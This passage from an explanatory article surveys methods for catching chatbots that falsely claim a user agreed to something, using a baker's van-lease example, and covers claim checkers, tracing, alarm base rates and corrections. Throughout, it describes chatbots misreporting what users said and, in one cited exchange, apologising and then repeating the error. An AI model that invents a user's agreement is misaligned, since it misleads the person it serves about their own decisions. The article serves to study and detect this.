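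Before applying the test, the reader has to restate the sentence so that it makes sense alone. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers, "He was 25 years old." The reader tests the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Step 2 above does the same for "given your decision", which becomes "According to her messages, the baker has decided to lease". That sentence is plainly false.

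Rashkin and colleagues also showed annotators the source only after they had judged whether a statement was clear, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps generously. A checker that reads the baker's messages first might likewise take "given your decision" to mean some smaller decision she did make.

Automatic scoring proved harder. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced BEGIN, a collection of about 12,000 chatbot replies that people sorted into those a given document fully supported, those it didn't, and generic remarks such as "I don't know about that". The paper then used BEGIN to test the scoring methods of the time. No classifier scored above 46% on F1, which combines the share of a checker's alarms that are right with the share of errors it finds. The methods relied heavily on shared words, and on average they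 scored unsupported replies that copied the document's wording higher than supported replies that paraphrased it.

A checker with that weakness would do badly on claims of agreement. For example, "You said leasing was ideal" shares its key words with "Leasing would be ideal if I only needed the van for a year" but omits the condition.

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, came closer to the baker's problem, because one of the nine behaviours they looked for was a chatbot contradicting or misremembering something the user had said. GPT-3.5 scored 18.6 on F1 for this label, averaged over two sets of human labels. The two sets scored only 48.8 against each other, so people often disagreed too. Across all nine behaviours, the model's mistakes included forgetting earlier messages and confusing who had said what. Finch and colleagues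 suggest comparing a reply with one earlier turn at a time. That might also have helped in Bensen's sessions, where models missed a reversed meaning and nobody had told them which two passages to compare.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but newer models may still have trouble with what people only hint at. In *Can large language models interpret unstructured chat data on dynamic group decision-making* (2026), Lim, Sato and colleagues had a model read Japanese group chats in which friends chose a restaurant. The model reliably picked up what people stated outright but struggled with implicit signals that human readers readily identified. The reluctance in "Perhaps, but" is one such signal, and a judge that read it as a yes would accept a false claim of agreement.

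However, *Finding Common Ground* (2025) reports that models detect agreement well in simulated planning meetings and beat some systems trained specifically to recognize people's stances. The participants in those meetings were also models, and they may have stated their positions more plainly than friends discussing dinner would. One precaution is to give a judge more specific questions than whether the user agreed. The debating platform that Robinson and colleagues built prompts the model with separate questions about concession and retraction. A checker could similarly ask whether the baker accepted leasing, whether she attached a condition, and whether anyone has met it.

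### Turn-by-turn checking

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) checks a chatbot's replies in order. A model first splits each reply into single claims, including anything the reply takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique and the claim that the assistant didn't know this. "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice" should likewise yield one claim that leasing is the better choice and another that this was established earlier. The checker then has to accept or reject the claim of prior agreement, which a reader might overlook.

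The model compares each claim with a reference document and with claims stored from the chatbot's earlier replies. If it can't verify a claim, it labels the claim as contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (mainly opinions) or an abstention (such as "I don't know").

On four sets of conversations, VISTA was nearly always better than two existing methods at spotting replies that contained something unverifiable. On the largest set, using DeepSeek-V3, it classified 81.7% of replies correctly, compared with 63.8% for FActScore, which also splits text into claims but ignores the conversation, and 55.5% for a single judge prompt. Lewis and colleagues had three linguistics students label 888 claims, and VISTA running on GPT-5 matched the students' labels on 81.5% of them. Only eight of those claims were contradictions, so they added a separate test with 250 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts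 an earlier remark and 250 in which nobody does.

The table shows GPT-5's results on that test. The rate of wrong flags is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Contradictions found | Sound dialogues wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA as designed | 15.2% | 6.8% | 24.9 |
| VISTA with the full dialogue | 86.4% | 14.4% | 86.1 |
| A single judge prompt | 86.8% | 8.0% | 89.1 |

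As designed, VISTA uses the dialogue to split replies into claims but not to verify them. Lewis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two claims, that the assistant's brother lives out of town and that he lives in the city. Out of context, these could be about two brothers. The omission would be worse for the baker because the store contains only the chatbot's claims, so her "Perhaps, but" would never reach the verification step.

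With the full dialogue, VISTA found far more contradictions, but it also flagged twice as many dialogues that had none. With GPT-5, a simpler method in which one judge reads the conversation and gives a verdict did slightly better on both measures, though weaker models generally benefited from VISTA's list of claims. The test used speakers who contradicted themselves, which is a different error from misreporting what the user said. Current models are stronger than GPT-5 and may need VISTA's extra steps even less.

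### Why repetition isn't evidence

VISTA's store keeps verified claims and opinions. In one example, the chatbot says early on that everyone called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. When it later calls him the king again, the reference document is about Michael Jackson, but the checker verifies the claim from the store. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot is consistent. But if the checker stored "leasing is the better choice" as an opinion, the chatbot could repeat it later and pass the check.

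A model's repetition of its own claim can't show that the user agreed. Once "we've established" is in the input, the model is likely to write something similar again whether or not the user ever accepted the point. Evidence supports agreement only if it is more likely to appear when the user agreed than when they didn't, so even ten repetitions don't make agreement more probable. They may still persuade a judge, since a transcript that mentions a decision ten times looks like one in which somebody made a decision.

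*TEA-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, uses a checker that accepts only the user's earlier statements and tool results as grounds for a claim. Checking a claim of agreement also requires the chatbot's turns, because they show what it offered. If the user writes "yes, do that", the checker has to read the previous message to find out what "that" is. But only the user's turn can show that they accepted the offer. The model that made the claim should not be asked to verify it, because some models' reports on their own guesses matched the judge's poorly in *MirageBench*.

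### Tracing a claim through several turns

In a long conversation, a claim may depend on a chain of earlier turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service. In turn 28, an agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Standard attribution methods, which score how much each earlier passage influenced a statement, give the highest score to turn 27, which only confirms the cancellation. But the refund depends on turn 24, where the agent worked out that the customer was eligible. The agent based this on the customer's health reason from turn 23 and a booking record from turn 9, which it had found through the user ID in turn 3.

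Tokengeist applies the scoring repeatedly. When it reaches an assistant turn, it looks for the earlier turns that influenced that one, and so on back. It stops at turns from the user or the system. When it reaches a tool's result, it moves to the turn in which the assistant called the tool and continues from there. By default, it follows up to three turns at each step and goes back at most eight steps.

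Tang and colleagues tested repeated tracing on 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. They measured source recall, the share of a statement's original sources that a method finds. Across four models, source recall rose from 11–38% with a single pass to 82–94% with repeated tracing. A single pass did well when a statement came directly from its source, but failed when the assistant had already used the source in an earlier reply and the statement drew on that reply. Tang and colleagues call this provenance collapse, and it could easily happen in the baker's conversation. After twenty messages about signs and routes, the nearest source for "given your decision to lease" might be the chatbot's own list of lease policies.

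Tracing finds the turns to read in step 3, but it can't replace the judgment in step 4. A trace from "we've established that leasing is better" might run back through "leasing may suit you" to the baker's opening question. That trace would correctly end at a message from the user, but she only asked whether to lease or buy. A trace can also end at the instructions of a developer, such as a leasing company, that can't agree to a lease on her behalf.

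The results are also limited because models produced the reference answers, and people checked only a small part of them. The conversations all came from tests of agents that use tools, so ordinary advice like the baker's might be easier or harder to trace. Tokengeist works from a transcript alone, so a small open model can trace a conversation that a closed model generated.

### How many alarms would be right

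Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's turns contain a false claim of agreement, and that a checker catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the sound turns. In 10,000 turns, 200 contain a false claim, and the checker flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. The share of its 670 alarms that are right is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 180 / 670 ≈ 27%.

The checker classifies about 95% of all turns correctly, but nearly three in four of its alarms are false. Sound turns outnumber false claims by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on sound turns produces more false alarms than correct ones. With the rates from GPT-5's contradiction test, about 18% of the single judge's alarms would be correct, and about 11% of those from VISTA with the full dialogue.

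The 2% is an assumption. In a study by Finch and colleagues, people marked roughly 9% of chatbot replies as contradicting or misremembering the user. At that rate, about 64% of the same checker's alarms would be correct. But those chatbots were much weaker than today's, and the label also covers errors that don't involve agreements.

The first step, searching for phrases that refer back to an agreement, helps more than a slightly better judge would. Suppose one turn in ten contains such a phrase, and the checker judges only those turns. The 200 false claims are now among 1,000 turns instead of 10,000. The checker still catches 180 of them, but it wrongly flags only 40 of the 800 sound turns, so 82% of its flags are correct. This assumes that the search finds every such phrase. A search for "as we agreed" alone would be precise but would miss "the lease you chose". A search broad enough to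 catch every phrase like that would also return many harmless turns.

The quotation makes the remaining false alarms quicker to check. Software can confirm that the quoted words occur in a message from the user, and a person can then compare two sentences in a few seconds. An "unsupported" verdict is harder to confirm, because there may be nothing to quote. The checker can show the nearest turn it found, but a person who doubts the verdict still has to search the conversation.

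The harm from a false alarm also depends on when the check happens. If it runs on a draft, the chatbot can replace "Since we've established that leasing is better, you will need..." with "If you lease, you will need...", and the baker loses almost nothing if the alarm was wrong. Once she has read the claim, the chatbot has to correct it openly, and a needless correction would confuse her.

### Correcting the claim

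A useful correction quotes the earlier turn, states whether the point is settled, and revisits whatever the chatbot based on the supposed agreement. The van chatbot could write, "I said we'd established that leasing is better, but we hadn't. You asked to see the five-year costs first, and I didn't provide them. Here they are, including insurance for both a leased van and one you own." "Sorry, you're right" does none of this. In the Nancy B. exchange, a chatbot gave a similar reply and then repeated the error.

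The chatbot first has to find where the error began. The checker in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) is instructed to find the earliest turn that contains a false statement, and the paper's worked example then traces the error into later turns. If the chatbot corrected only its latest "given your decision", the original "we've established" would still be in its input, and the chatbot could rely on it again.

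The repair should change only what the error affected. In Wu and colleagues' CharDuplex system, the checker fixes a single turn where possible. If the fix changes information that later replies used, the checker revises those replies too and then checks the conversation again. In the baker's case, the list of lease policies, the removable signs and the routes planned around a mileage limit all depend on leasing, but her need for insurance and her customers' addresses do not.

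*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) maps these dependencies during the conversation. A model labels what each message does, such as offering, undermining or revising a hypothesis, or resolving a question. Ordinary software then records what each claim rests on and whether it still stands. In one scenario, a team chooses a design based on three assumptions, and one member dissents on the record. When one assumption fails, the software should flag the design decision and leave a separate decision about access control alone. It can answer such a query in under a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns.

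They tested the map on, among other things, long lists of facts, 35–40% of which are later replaced. When the updates arrived in structured form, accuracy on simple questions rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. The method guarantees that the software finds every dependency on the map, but a model builds the map. If the model recorded "Perhaps, but" as resolving the question, all later advice about leases would look well founded. The method also counts both active and resolved claims as standing, so to check a claim of agreement, the software would have to accept only claims marked "resolved".

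### Asking instead

The chatbot could have avoided the problem by asking the user, "Have you decided between leasing and buying, or would you like the five-year costs first?" If she hasn't decided, she only has to say so, whereas "since we've established" requires her to notice the claim, remember what she wrote and contradict the chatbot. Anyone checking later can also quote her answer.

The wording of the question matters because a user in a hurry will probably give the answer it suggests, as with "So you're leasing, then?" *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) studies people who leave a meeting wrongly believing they agree, and uses a model to write questions that expose where they differ. Each question concerns a concrete decision and offers two to four plausible options in neutral terms. One sample question begins, "When you agreed to 'finalize the deliverable'", which is safe only if the person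 did agree to that.

Shaikh and colleagues found that models ask questions less often than people do, but a chatbot that confirmed every point would be tiresome. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. If answering takes the baker ten seconds and redoing a plan takes her twenty minutes, asking saves her time on average whenever the chance of being wrong exceeds 10/1,200, or about 0.8%. If a wrong guess would waste only thirty seconds, the chance has to exceed one in three.

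That sum leaves out people's tendency to stop reading requests for confirmation when they get them constantly. A "yes" given without reading is poor evidence of agreement, even though it looks perfect in the record. *Jarvis* (2026), a voice assistant that listens to groups discussing a document, limits interruptions in two ways. It waits a few turns before correcting a mistake, so that the group can correct it first, and it stays quiet for a while after stepping in. The first limit wouldn't suit the baker, since nobody else in the conversation can correct the chatbot, and each turn it waits adds more advice that assumes a lease.

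The chatbot can save its questions for steps that are hard to undo. Before it sends the user's business details to three leasing companies, it should ask whether she has decided to lease. When it is only listing insurance policies, it can write "if you lease" instead of asking.
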